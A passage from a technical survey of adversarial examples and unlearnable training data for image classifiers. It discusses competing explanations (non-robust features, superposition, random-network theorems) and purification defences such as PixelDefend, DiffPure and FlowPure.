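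*How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (Ye, Su and Qian, 2025) reports signs of this difference in real networks. It counts a parameter as learnable if small changes in its layer's weights could change the training loss a lot. On CIFAR-10, error-minimising noise left 19% as many learnable parameters as clean training, and a one-pixel shortcut left 16% as many. Targeted Adversarial Poisoning left 64% more than clean training. All three reduced test accuracy from 94% to 30% or less. Networks therefore seem to learn little from the first two kinds of data and a lot that is wrong from the third. The measure is less convincing on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where five of the six methods tested left more learnable parameters than clean training while cutting accuracy to 5% or less.

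### Twenty attack steps or 250

Early results on error-maximising noise seemed to conflict. Huang and colleagues, who introduced error-minimising noise in 2021, found that ordinary adversarial examples did not stop networks from learning. In the same year, Fowl and colleagues found that adversarial examples prevented learning very effectively. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) point out in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* that the first result came from 20-step attacks and the second from 250-step attacks.

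Both results can therefore be right. They probably differ because an attack can cross the decision boundary in a few steps and use the remaining steps to make the image look more like the wrong class to the network, within the same budget. If an owner also pushes all the cats towards "dog", the added dog features consistently go with the label "cat", and a new network can learn that false rule. An image that has barely crossed the boundary carries less of this misleading signal, so most of what the network learns from it is still correct.

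### Linear shortcuts

The leading explanation of unlearnable examples is that a linear classifier can predict the label from the added noise alone. In 2022, Yu and colleagues found that such a classifier could do this almost perfectly for every method they examined. They concluded that networks learn the noise as a shortcut and neglect the picture.

Liu and colleagues used this idea to build their own method. They train a linear classifier on the clean images and then look for a perturbation $\delta$ for each image that minimises

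$$\lambda\,L\big(f_{\text{lin}}(\delta),\,y\big)+(1-\lambda)\,D\big(f_{\text{lin}}(x-\delta),\,\text{uniform}\big).$$

The first term makes the perturbation by itself point to the label. The published image is the original minus the perturbation, and the second term makes the classifier undecided about it. Protecting CIFAR-10 took 41 seconds, compared with about 15 hours for one method that uses deep networks. A ResNet-18 trained on the protected data classified 12.77% of clean test images correctly, compared with 92.11% without protection. Simple linear patterns are therefore enough to make data unlearnable for a deep network.

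Liu and colleagues then tested whether networks trained on protected data classify images by the noise. They showed these networks images carrying perturbations from other, randomly chosen images. Networks trained with the linear method predicted the perturbation's label 96.60% of the time, and those trained with one of the shortcut methods did so 99.52% of the time. The figure was only 17.71% for Robust Error-Minimising noise, which was designed to withstand adversarial training. This noise still reduced clean accuracy to about 23%, so it must work in some other way, perhaps through the combination of the noise with the image it was made for.

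Liu and colleagues suggest that all these methods work by making deep networks behave more like linear ones. As evidence, they measure how much accuracy networks lose under the fast gradient sign method. The accuracy of a network trained on CIFAR-10 with half of its images protected fell from 89.73% to 22.13% under a one-step attack of 2/255. The accuracy of a network trained on about the same number of clean images, with no protected ones, fell from 87.69% to 38.23%. All eight methods they tested made networks more vulnerable to this attack, by 1 to 25 percentage points.

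The extra vulnerability matters whether or not linearity causes it. The protected images hardly affected clean accuracy, but they gave the network something else to respond to, which an attacker may be able to imitate. However, the test measures linearity only indirectly. A network can fail a one-step attack because its decision boundary lies close to the images, even if that boundary is highly curved, and a linear model with small enough weights would pass. Ye and colleagues also doubt that shortcuts explain everything, and regard them as one cause that is very effective in classification.

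### Where protection fails

A shortcut works only if it predicts the label the network is learning. Ye and colleagues trained a network on images of indoor scenes from the Taskonomy dataset to do four tasks at once: recognise the type of scene, find key points, estimate depth and divide the image into regions. Perturbations that ruin single-task classifiers did little harm to this network. One reason may be that a pattern marking an image's class doesn't indicate how far away each wall is, so the network still has to learn from the scene itself.

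Protection also depends on covering nearly all of the data. When Liu and colleagues left 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images clean, the network reached 88.56% from those images alone, and adding the protected ones made almost no difference. Accuracy collapsed only when more than 80% of the images carried the noise. To explain this, suppose that a share $\alpha$ of the training images is protected, and let $L_c$ and $L_u$ be the average losses on the clean and protected images. One small training step changes the clean loss by about

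$$-\eta\,\nabla L_c\cdot\big[(1-\alpha)\nabla L_c+\alpha\nabla L_u\big].$$

Liu and colleagues found that the two average gradients are nearly perpendicular, so the last term is close to zero and the protected images neither help nor hinder learning from the clean ones. Their total contribution to predictions on clean training images is nearly zero.

Simple processing can remove some kinds of noise. Converting the images to grey raised accuracy from 24.82% to 89.15% for error-minimising noise, but accuracy was only 17.01% for noise from the linear method. Heavy JPEG compression worked against both, giving accuracies of 80.94% and 76.71% respectively, compared with 83.90% for equally compressed clean images.

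Pretrained networks are also difficult to protect against, since they can recognise much of the real content before they are trained on the noise. Zhang and colleagues list a 2026 method, BAIT, designed for this case. They also warn that low test accuracy alone does not show that a network has learned nothing from the pictures. In their experiments, small changes to the weights could recover knowledge that the protection was supposed to withhold, a weakness they call "shallow" unlearnability.

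### What the model learns instead

The objectives for adversarial training and error-maximising noise use the same loss but take the minimum and maximum in opposite orders. In adversarial training, the perturbations change along with the network, so none stays a reliable clue to the label for long. The network has to use what the attack cannot erase, which in easy images is mostly strong features of the real content, some of them shared between classes. In hard images, often only the details that identify a single picture remain.

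The owner of unlearnable data sets the perturbations before training, so a network can learn from the noise itself. With error-minimising noise and shortcuts, it learns an added pattern that is missing from clean test images. With error-maximising noise, it learns features that occur in clean images but attaches them to the wrong classes. A false rule learned from thousands of images affects almost every prediction, whereas memorising a hard image does relatively little damage to other predictions unless the image resembles another class.

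Adversarial training can also undo the protection. Liu and colleagues adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 images protected by their linear method. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, equal to the size of the protective noise, accuracy on clean test images was 79.25%, compared with 80.59% for adversarial training on unprotected images. With a budget of 2/255, accuracy was 78.15% after training on protected images and 88.31% after training on unprotected ones. The larger attacks could erase the added pattern, so the network had to learn from the pictures instead.

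## Explanations based on features, geometry and architecture

Error-maximising noise can ruin a training set because adversarial perturbations contain patterns that a network can learn. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) had already used such patterns to explain adversarial examples, and many researchers now accept that explanation. Other explanations start from the geometry of the input space or from the network's architecture. Some describe, in different terms, the same process as the sum over training examples, but one, if correct, would mean that the training examples explain much less.

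### Non-robust features

In this account, a feature is any function that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled $+1$ and $-1$, a feature $g$ is useful if $y\,g(x)$ is positive on average, so that its sign tends to match the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image:

$$\mathbb E\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\, y\,g(x+\delta)\Big]>0.$$

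A feature that is useful but fails this test is *non-robust*. Non-robust features predict the class of clean images even though people cannot see them, so a network trained for accuracy learns them along with the robust ones. An attacker only has to reverse the non-robust features.

Ilyas and colleagues tested this with images whose only useful link to their labels was a perturbation. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they picked a target class at random, made a small perturbation, of $\ell_2$ length at most 0.5, that pushed a standard network towards that class, and relabelled the image as the target class. About nine in ten of these labels look wrong to a person, such as "ship" for a picture of a dog. Yet a new network trained only on these images classified 63.3% of clean test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%.

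In a harder version, a fixed rule set the target class from the true class, so the visible content of each class was always paired with the same wrong label. The new network still classified 43.7% of clean test images correctly. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated both experiments on CIFAR-10 with similar results.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Reduced version of ImageNet | CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues |
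|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% | 94.1% |
| Perturbed, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% | 62.0% |
| Perturbed, labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% | 33.4% |

This is strong evidence that ordinary attacks add real information about the target class. A second experiment gave a less clear result. Ilyas and colleagues altered the training images to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust network. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, their network classified 42.2% of images correctly under attacks of size 3/255, but only 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. They conclude that ordinary training had again found non-robust features, even in images made to exclude them.

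*Natural Jammers* (2026) adds that non-robust features can mislead a network without any attack, since adversarially trained networks do better than standard ones on some clean test images. It also describes a 2023 argument that these features are useful only in supervised training, which uses labelled examples. If so, they depend on how the network learns as well as on the images.

### Attacks that carry no features

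Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built attacks that work on one network but contain nothing that another can learn. The method needs the network under attack, $f$, and ten others, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, trained on the same data from different random starts. The attacker looks for an image $x'$ close to $x$ that minimises

$$L(f,x',t)+\frac1{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x',y).$$

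The first term pushes $f$ towards the target class $t$, while the second keeps the other ten networks predicting the correct class $y$. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, these attacks fooled $f$ on 98.6% of images, but only 0.8% of them produced the same wrong answer in a newly trained network. For ordinary attacks, the figures were 99.6% and 52.1%.

Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment, moving every label to the next class on the list. A network trained on ordinary attacks classified 23.7% of clean test images correctly. One trained on the new attacks classified only 2.5% correctly and assigned 75.9% to the class after the correct one. The network could learn nothing from the new perturbations, so it learned the false rule from the visible pictures.

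Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from features. They also pointed out that the attacks from which models learned nothing were the ones that failed to transfer to other models, as they would expect from their account.

Crawford and colleagues measured how common each kind of attack is. They attacked one CIFAR-10 network and recorded how much each successful attack changed the average output of four others trained from different random starts. They then divided that change by the typical difference between clean images of the two classes. A value near 1 means the attack also changed the picture's apparent class for the other networks, while a value near 0 means it exploited a peculiarity of the attacked network, which they call an adversarial bug.

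| Budget | Accuracy under attack | Successful attacks with a value below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Bugs are therefore common among the smallest successful attacks and rare among those at the usual budget. They still exist at 8/255, where Nakkiran found them for nearly every image, but projected gradient descent tends to use features when the budget allows it. Bugs are also easier to disrupt, since small random crops, rotations and colour changes restored the correct answer for about 86% of Nakkiran-style attacks, while 95% of ordinary attacks still produced the target class.

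Bugs are harder than features to explain through training examples. All five networks learned from the same images, so the training set alone cannot determine a weakness that only one of them has. The training examples' contributions may still change under attack, but how they change depends on the network's random initialization.

### Perturbations as sums of training examples

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, connect features with training examples in a network simple enough for a proof. It has one hidden layer, and its activation function is a leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative inputs instead of setting them to zero. The training examples must be nearly perpendicular and training must continue indefinitely. The network then gives the same labels as the linear function

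$$g(z)=\sum_k\lambda_k\,y_k\,x_k\cdot z,$$

where every $\lambda_k$ is positive. The strongest attack of length $\epsilon$ on this boundary, aimed at label $t_n$, adds to $x_n$ the perturbation

$$\eta_n=\epsilon\,t_n\,\frac{\sum_k\lambda_k y_k x_k}{\big\|\sum_k\lambda_k y_k x_k\big\|}.$$

The perturbation is a weighted sum of the training examples. It looks like noise because it combines so many of them, but each example enters the sum with the sign of its label.

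Now train a second network on the perturbed examples with the labels $t_n$. If the perturbed examples are still nearly perpendicular, the new network labels inputs by the sign of

$$\frac{\sum_n\lambda'_n t_n\,x_n\cdot z}{\sum_n\lambda'_n}\;+\;\epsilon\,\frac{g(z)}{\big\|\sum_k\lambda_k y_k x_k\big\|},$$

where the $\lambda'_n$ are the new network's weights on its examples. The relabelled pictures produce the first term and the perturbations produce the second, which is the original classifier multiplied by a positive number. With random labels, the first term largely cancels as the number of examples grows, but every perturbation adds to the second.

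The 100 perpendicular points show how this works. Let $S=\sum_i y_ix_i$, so the original linear model is $w=S/d$. Give each point a random new label $t_n$ and a perturbation of length 10 towards it, which is $0.01\,t_nS$. One training step on the new data gives

$$w'=\frac1d\sum_n t_n\,(x_n+0.01\,t_nS)=\frac1d\sum_n t_nx_n+w,$$

because $t_n^2=1$ and there are 100 points. The original model reappears, together with a random part. Consider a new input $z=0.1\,S$, which overlaps slightly with every training point in the direction of its label. The original model gives it a score of 10. The new one also gets 10 from the perturbations, and typically between −1 and 1 from the random part, so it gives the right answer.

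The method can fail on an input that closely resembles a few training examples. At training point $j$, the new model's score is $t_j+y_j$, which is zero whenever the new label is wrong. Kumano and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the two networks agree except on roughly such inputs. Their main result covers random labels, and their separate analysis of the case where every label is reversed needs a further assumption. In the example above, reversing every label would make the two parts cancel exactly. Kumano and colleagues also show that perturbations added to random noise can teach a network to classify natural data it has never seen.

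In this setting, the feature account and the training-example account describe the same thing, because the "feature" in a perturbation is what remains after adding up many training examples with their labels. The accounts have different implications for a model trained on a new sample of images. The individual contributions would come from different images, but the features would stay much the same if they belong to the data distribution.

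### Superposition

A network can also be fragile because of how it stores features. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions cannot all be perpendicular, and activating one feature partly activates others. This interference is usually small on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many features whose interference adds up.

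Suppose a network represents five classes by directions spaced equally around a circle, 72 degrees apart. An input contains evidence of 1 for class 1 and 0.8 for its neighbour, class 2. The overlap between neighbours is $\cos 72°\approx0.31$, so the scores are about 1.25 and 1.11, and the network correctly chooses class 1. Adding evidence of 0.13 for class 3 lowers the score for class 1 to 1.142, because the directions for classes 1 and 3 point partly away from each other, and raises the score for class 2, which is next to class 3, to 1.149. The network now chooses class 2, although class 1 still has the most evidence. If each class had its own separate dimension, the added evidence would have changed only the score for class 3.

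*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) studies small networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. These networks store more features when each one occurs less often, so Gorton and Lewis controlled the amount of superposition by varying how often features occurred. Networks with more features per dimension were generally easier to attack, except where pairs of features took opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension.

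Gorton and Lewis also examined ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet. Nobody can count the features in such a network directly, so they used sparse autoencoders, which rebuild another network's internal activity from a few active features at a time. The autoencoders rebuilt the activity of more robust networks more accurately, which suggests less superposition. Projected gradient descent raised the number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, but the fast gradient sign method raised it only to 128. They could not change superposition directly in these networks, so their evidence that it causes vulnerability comes from the small networks.

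*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) links this to non-robust features. In a similar small network with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, adversarial training discarded exactly the 70 weak ones. However, this result was almost guaranteed, because the attacks had a length of about 1 and no weak feature ever exceeded 0.2, so an attack could easily outweigh them.

The most detailed test comes from Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They trained linear networks that had to pass evidence about many classes through a narrow layer. If $W_e$ maps the input to that layer and $w_j$ is the direction for class $j$, the best perturbation for moving an input from class $j$ towards class $k$ is proportional to

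$$W_e^{\top}(w_k-w_j).$$

Attacks found by projected gradient descent matched this direction closely, with average cosines of 0.92 to 0.97. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, with a narrow layer before the output. They used the class directions to predict how an attack would affect classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten. Interference between class directions therefore explains little about attacks on a network with room for all its classes, although features in earlier layers may still interfere. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but not necessary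 for it.

This account is compatible with one based on training examples, because training determines how the directions are arranged. Stevinson and colleagues showed this by changing which classes tended to appear together in the data. When the correlations were strong and consistent, networks with different random starting weights arranged the classes in nearly the same way, but without correlations the arrangements varied between networks.

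### How much of the input space each class fills

Salvatore and colleagues' explanation concerns the images that a network confidently assigns to a class, which spread over far more dimensions than natural images do. To sample them, Salvatore and colleagues start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network gives the class a probability of more than 90%. They then measure the dimension of the sample by

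$$d_{\text{PR}}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is now the variance of the images along the $j$th principal direction. If the images vary equally in $d$ directions and not at all in the others, this gives $d$.

Salvatore and colleagues use a random ellipsoid in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images to illustrate how a class gets closer to every image as it fills more dimensions. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises to the maximum, its average squared distance from a random point falls from about 500 to about 50.

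They then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks. The average dimension of a class fell from about 3,060 for a standard network to about 250 for the most robust one. They plot the negative correlation between dimension and robustness but don't give a coefficient. ImageNet networks showed the same pattern. In the most robust CIFAR-10 networks, a few samples from the lowest-dimensional classes looked like horses, dogs or deer, while samples from standard networks looked like noise.

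Part of this correlation probably comes from how dimension is measured. A noise image needs only a tiny change before a standard network classifies it confidently, so the samples are still almost pure noise. A sample of one million pure noise images, the size used here, would have a measured dimension of about 3,063. The measured dimension therefore depends partly on how much the images had to change, which is itself a kind of robustness.

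A class can also fill half the input space without being fragile. Nakkiran considers the task of telling all-white images from all-black ones, with pixel values near 1 and −1. A classifier that uses average brightness assigns half of all possible images to each class, yet it withstands changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. A ResNet18 that also had to fit 10% wrong labels failed at changes of 0.01. Robustness depends on how close the boundary comes to natural images, which dimension alone does not determine.

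Even if the correlation is causal, it is compatible with an account based on training examples. A standard training set contains no noise images, so the network's response to them depends on how it generalises from photographs. Class dimension is a property of the trained network, and the contributions of training examples could help explain how training produced it.

### Networks with random weights

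*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) poses a more direct challenge by proving a theorem about convolutional networks with random, untrained weights. For a fixed input $x$ with values between −1 and 1, and weights drawn from the usual starting distribution, a single gradient step changes the sign of the network's output with probability at least 95%. The length of the step does not grow with the size of the image, so for a typical image with $d$ values it is of order $\|x\|/\sqrt d$.

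The proof bounds three quantities, each with high probability. The output at $x$ is at most $a$ in size, the gradient there has length at least $C$, and within a distance of $2a/C$ the gradient changes by at most $C/3$. The gradient therefore keeps a length of at least $2C/3$ throughout that region. Following it for a distance of $2a/C$ changes the output by at least

$$\frac{2a}{C}\cdot\frac{2C}{3}=\frac{4a}{3},$$

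which is more than enough to change its sign. The version with a single step needs some further technical work.

Earlier theorems covered fully connected networks. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) proved that most ReLU networks whose layers get narrower with depth are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues showed in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) that one gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example in a random two-layer network. Daniely and Mehalel assume a fixed number of layers, layers that do not widen much and a smooth activation function, so their result does not cover ReLU networks.

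*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) points out that high-dimensional geometry can explain why nearly every input has an adversarial example nearby, but not why simple attacks find it so easily. The proofs above explain this for random networks, where simple attacks work because the gradient points in almost the same direction all the way to the decision boundary.

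An untrained network has no contributions from training examples, so an attack can only act through $f_0$. Small adversarial perturbations do not require training examples, and training may not remove the vulnerability. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (2022) proves that networks trained by any algorithm stay vulnerable as long as their weights remain close to their random starting values.

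The theorem shows that networks are very sensitive to their inputs before training. But an untrained network has learned nothing for an attack to defeat, and its output for a panda is arbitrary even without an attack. Trained networks may be fragile for a different reason, and training can greatly reduce the initial sensitivity, as adversarial training does.

### Linearity and errors in noise

The proof for random networks resembles Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that many tiny changes add up in a nearly linear model. Linearity explains how an attack can succeed, but not why the model's weights make it vulnerable, since the brightness classifier is also linear but very robust. Salvatore and colleagues object that linearity does not explain why iterated attacks work so much better than one-step attacks, since extra steps would gain nothing in a linear model.

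Another explanation treats adversarial examples as the nearest of the errors that a classifier makes on noisy images. Suppose that Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per value makes a network misclassify 1% of the noisy copies of an ImageNet picture. If the decision boundary is flat, it lies only 0.23 from the picture, because 1% of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. A typical noisy copy is about 39 from the picture, so the nearest error is far closer. This explanation relates two kinds of error but doesn't explain where the boundary comes from, so it is compatible with all the other accounts.

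### What training examples still explain

The random-network theorems do not explain why attacks transfer between models. An untrained network's output weights are as likely to be positive as negative, so a perturbation that raises one random network's output is equally likely to raise or lower another's. If attacks on trained networks came mostly from their random starting weights, they would rarely transfer between networks with different starting weights, but about half of the ordinary attacks in Nakkiran's experiment did.

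Tsilivis and Kempe's wide two-layer networks had loss gradients that pointed in nearly the same direction, even when the networks started from different random functions. If those starting functions had dominated, the gradients would have pointed in unrelated directions, so the shared training data are a better explanation.

Attacks can transfer between networks with different architectures. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. Attacks on the ResNet-50 most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these images. In Stevinson and colleagues' small networks, attacks transferred 5% of the time when the classes were uncorrelated, 33% when they were correlated in pairs and 98% when one pattern of correlation covered all of them. When two of these small networks differ only by a rotation of their internal directions, they have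 exactly the same best attacks, so the directions' arrangement relative to one another has to match, rather than their absolute orientation.

Training examples also affect how large an attack has to be. A random linear model in 10,000 dimensions whose outputs are typically about 1 on inputs of length 100 has a weight vector of length about 1, so a change of length 1 is usually enough to flip the label. The linear model trained on 100 perpendicular points needs a change of length 10, which makes it ten times as robust at those points. Each additional unrelated (perpendicular) example reduces the required length, and with 10,000 of them the trained model is no more robust than the random one.

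For real images, *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) finds that attacks need smaller changes at higher resolution. On one dataset, the mean squared change fell from 0.000667 to 0.0000432 as images grew from 64 to 400 pixels across. The typical change to a pixel therefore fell by a factor of 3.9, whereas the $1/\sqrt d$ rule for random networks predicts a factor of 6.25. The study does not establish whether geometry, the data or the networks are responsible.

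### Where the predictions differ

Researchers could help to separate these causes by replacing every pixel in the training and test images with a two-by-two block of identical pixels, which enlarges the images without adding detail. The attack needed to fool a linear model trained from zero weights would have the same length relative to the image as before, because the enlargement doubles all distances between examples. For a random network, the relative length should halve, because the image has four times as many values. If ordinary trained networks became easier to attack, the result would favour an explanation based on architecture.

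Varying the number of labels could test the superposition explanation. Feature averaging predicts that finer labels make a network more robust, and Sanyal and colleagues found this when they compared training on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 with training on its 20 groups. But the last layer of their ResNet-50 had 2,048 dimensions, more than enough for 100 perpendicular directions. A layer with 50 dimensions has room for 20 perpendicular directions but not 100. If interference is the main cause of vulnerability in that case, training on the finer labels should make the network easier to attack.

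If Salvatore and colleagues are right, shrinking the set of images a network assigns to a class should make the network harder to attack, however the developer does it. One could test this by training a network to put noise images in a separate "none of these" class. This should lower the measured dimension of the other classes without necessarily moving the boundaries near photographs. If photographs remained just as easy to attack, high dimension would be a symptom of fragility rather than its cause.

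Measuring how well attacks transfer between networks could distinguish the roles of individual images, shared features and random starting weights. A researcher would train pairs of networks of one design that share their training images, their starting weights, both or neither. All the images would come from the same distribution. If features are responsible, attacks should transfer about equally well whether or not the networks saw the same images. Better transfer between networks with the same images would show that individual examples matter, and better transfer between those with the same starting weights would suggest that the starting weights matter. Szegedy and colleagues' split-MNIST experiment did not test shared starting weights.

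The role of $f_0$ is easier to test. Setting the last layer's weights to zero before training, as Bell and colleagues did, makes $f_0$ constant. If such networks are as easy to attack as ordinary ones, $f_0$ is not the source of the weakness, although the random weights in earlier layers could still affect that weakness through the kernel.

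## Defences that perturb inputs to match the training data

If an attack moves an input away from the training examples that support the right answer, a defender could apply a second perturbation to move it back. *Purification* methods change an input before classification so that it looks more like the training data. They leave the classifier unchanged, whereas other defences, such as training with cluster labels, change what its neurons learn.

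The averaged network with ten clusters shows how purifying inputs could restore the balance of contributions. An attack of length 17.5 defeats the network at the first cluster's centre, but the perturbed input is still at least 72 away from every other centre. A purifier that moved each input to the nearest centre would therefore undo the attack completely. The first cluster would regain its full contribution, and the other nine would no longer counteract it.

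### The score and the two-mode example

A purifier needs to know which way to move an input. Many use the *score*, which is the gradient of the log density of the data:

$$s(x)=\nabla_x\log p(x).$$

It points in the direction in which the density $p$ rises fastest, so small steps along it lead to a nearby mode.

Suppose the data lie on a line. Half are gibbons, spread around −2 with variance 1, and half are pandas, spread around 2 with the same variance. The score is then

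$$s(x)=-x+2\tanh(2x).$$

At 0.5 the score is about +1.02, so a purifier that follows it takes a slightly unusual panda to the mode near 2. But if an attacker first moves that panda to −0.5, the score there is about −1.02, and the purifier takes it to the gibbon mode near −2. Purification raises an ideal classifier's confidence that the attacked input is a gibbon from 88% to 99.97%. The purifier can't distinguish the attacked panda from a real gibbon, which is about seven times as likely as a real panda to appear at −0.5.

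Each animal now has a second coordinate $u$, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 in both classes. Suppose the classifier's output is $x-u$. Its dependence on $u$ is useless but does almost no harm on ordinary inputs. An attacker who changes $u$ from 0 to 1 lowers the output for the panda at $x=0.5$ from 0.5 to −0.5. The score along $u$ is $-u/0.1^2$, which is −100 at the attacked input. One step of size 0.01 along the score returns $u$ to 0 and moves $x$ to 0.51, so the classifier is right again.

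Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, give the general rule for Gaussian data. A step of size $h$ multiplies a perturbation along a direction of variance $\sigma^2$ by

$$1-\frac{h}{\sigma^2}.$$

With $h=0.01$, a perturbation disappears if the data's variance in its direction is 0.01, and keeps 99% of its length if that variance is 1. Between two modes, a perturbation can grow. In the example, following the score pushes neighbouring points apart wherever $x$ is between about −0.66 and 0.66. Purification therefore works best against attacks in directions where the data hardly vary, and worst against attacks that move an input from one mode towards another.

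### PixelDefend

In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) proposed that adversarial examples fool classifiers because they lie where training data are rare. To measure this, they used PixelCNN, a generative model that assigns an image a probability by predicting its colour values one at a time. Attacks of size 8/255 made CIFAR-10 images much less probable under this model, even though it had no information about the attacks or the classifier.

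Random noise of the same size also made the images less probable, yet a ResNet still classified 87% of the noisy images correctly, compared with 0% under the strongest attack. Making an image less probable is therefore not enough to cause an error, because the direction of the perturbation also matters.

PixelDefend goes through the image row by row. It sets each colour value to whichever value within a defence budget of the current one has the highest probability under PixelCNN, given the pixels already purified. Song and colleagues chose this greedy search because a standard gradient method usually made the images less probable. They also had to limit the defence budget, because too large a budget would turn every input into the single most probable image.

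On CIFAR-10, with an attack budget of 8/255 and a defence budget of 16/255, PixelDefend raised a ResNet's accuracy under the strongest of several attacks from 0% to 46%. It lowered accuracy on clean images from 92% to 85%. The best combination, which used a classifier trained on fast gradient sign examples and purified only images that looked improbable, scored 90% on clean images and 70% under attack. On Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, PixelDefend alone scored 88% on clean images and 83% under attacks of 8/255.

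These attacks targeted the classifier without accounting for the purifier. Song and colleagues also tried to attack the whole system, but the gradients vanished in the long chain of pixel updates, and the attack returned the original images unchanged. This showed only that their attack had failed, but they took it as evidence that adversarial examples for the combined system are hard to find. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner worked around the vanishing gradients and cut PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% with perturbations limited to about 8/255.

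### Purifying with diffusion models and flows

Most recent purifiers use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The best-known is DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022. It starts by mixing the input $x$ with random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon.$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as $t$ grows, so a larger $t$ means more noise. DiffPure usually goes a tenth of the way to pure noise. A network then estimates the noise in $x_t$, subtracts part of it, adds a little fresh noise, and repeats this until it reaches a clean-looking image for the classifier. The noise estimate $\varepsilon_\theta$ also gives the score:

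$$s(x_t)\approx-\frac{\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

The added noise is meant to hide the adversarial perturbation, and the denoising is meant to restore the picture. More noise hides larger perturbations but also destroys more detail. DiffPure draws a random image that could plausibly have produced the noisy one, whereas a purifier that just follows the score moves to the top of a mode. DiffPure would usually fail on the panda at −0.5, which would end up at another point left of zero.

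Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *FlowPure*, trained a network to undo attacks directly. Each training pair consists of an attacked image $x_0$ and its clean original $x_1$. For a random $t$ between 0 and 1, the network receives the blend

$$x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,x_1$$

and learns to output the difference $x_1-x_0$. To purify an input, the method starts there and follows the network's output in small steps from $t=0$ to $t=1$.

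A CIFAR-10 classifier scored 95.81% on clean images and 0.04% on images attacked with projected gradient descent. With the FlowPure purifier in front of it, the classifier scored 96.00% on clean images and 92.23% on attacked ones, as long as the attacker did not know about the purifier. Accuracy fell to 1.17% once the attacker could compute gradients through the purifier. The purifier had learned to reverse one kind of attack, and a new attack could exploit the purifier itself.

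Another version of FlowPure works more like DiffPure. It blends 85% of the input image with 15% noise, then follows a flow that leads from pure noise to natural images, adding fresh noise on the way. Its accuracy on clean images was lower, at 89.60%, but its accuracy was still 43.12% under the attack that had almost completely defeated the first version.

### Stepping against the likely attack

Some defences use the classifier's gradients instead of a model of the data. In 2022, Alfarra and colleagues proposed an anti-adversary layer, which changes the input to lower the loss for the label that the classifier predicts. An attacker would do the opposite to an image that the classifier labels correctly.

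*Test-Time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost* (Yeh, Yu and Lu, 2025) reports that this layer raised an adversarially trained classifier's accuracy under AutoAttack from 60.05% to 79.21%. Clean accuracy stayed at 88.25%, as expected if the layer only reinforces the label the classifier already prefers. Such a layer could hardly repair an image whose label an attack has already flipped, because it would reinforce the wrong label, as the score did at −0.5. The gain therefore probably came from making successful attacks harder to find, not from repairing attacked images.

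Yeh and colleagues wanted to move images past the clean original and deeper into the correct class. They first tried this using the true labels, changing CIFAR-10 training images in steps that lowered the loss. Under attack, a ResNet-18 classified 0.18% of the images correctly with no steps, 83.64% after three steps and 100% after 20. However, a purifier would not have the true labels in practice, so the experiment shows only how well one could do if it were given them.

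They then trained a purifier called DISCO to turn an attacked image into a version one step beyond its clean original. Against an attacker who ignored the purifier, accuracy was 86.10%, compared with 73.13% when the target was the clean original. Accuracy fell to 56.21% when the targets were seven steps beyond the original. Moving further beyond the original apparently helps only if the purifier can predict the right direction.

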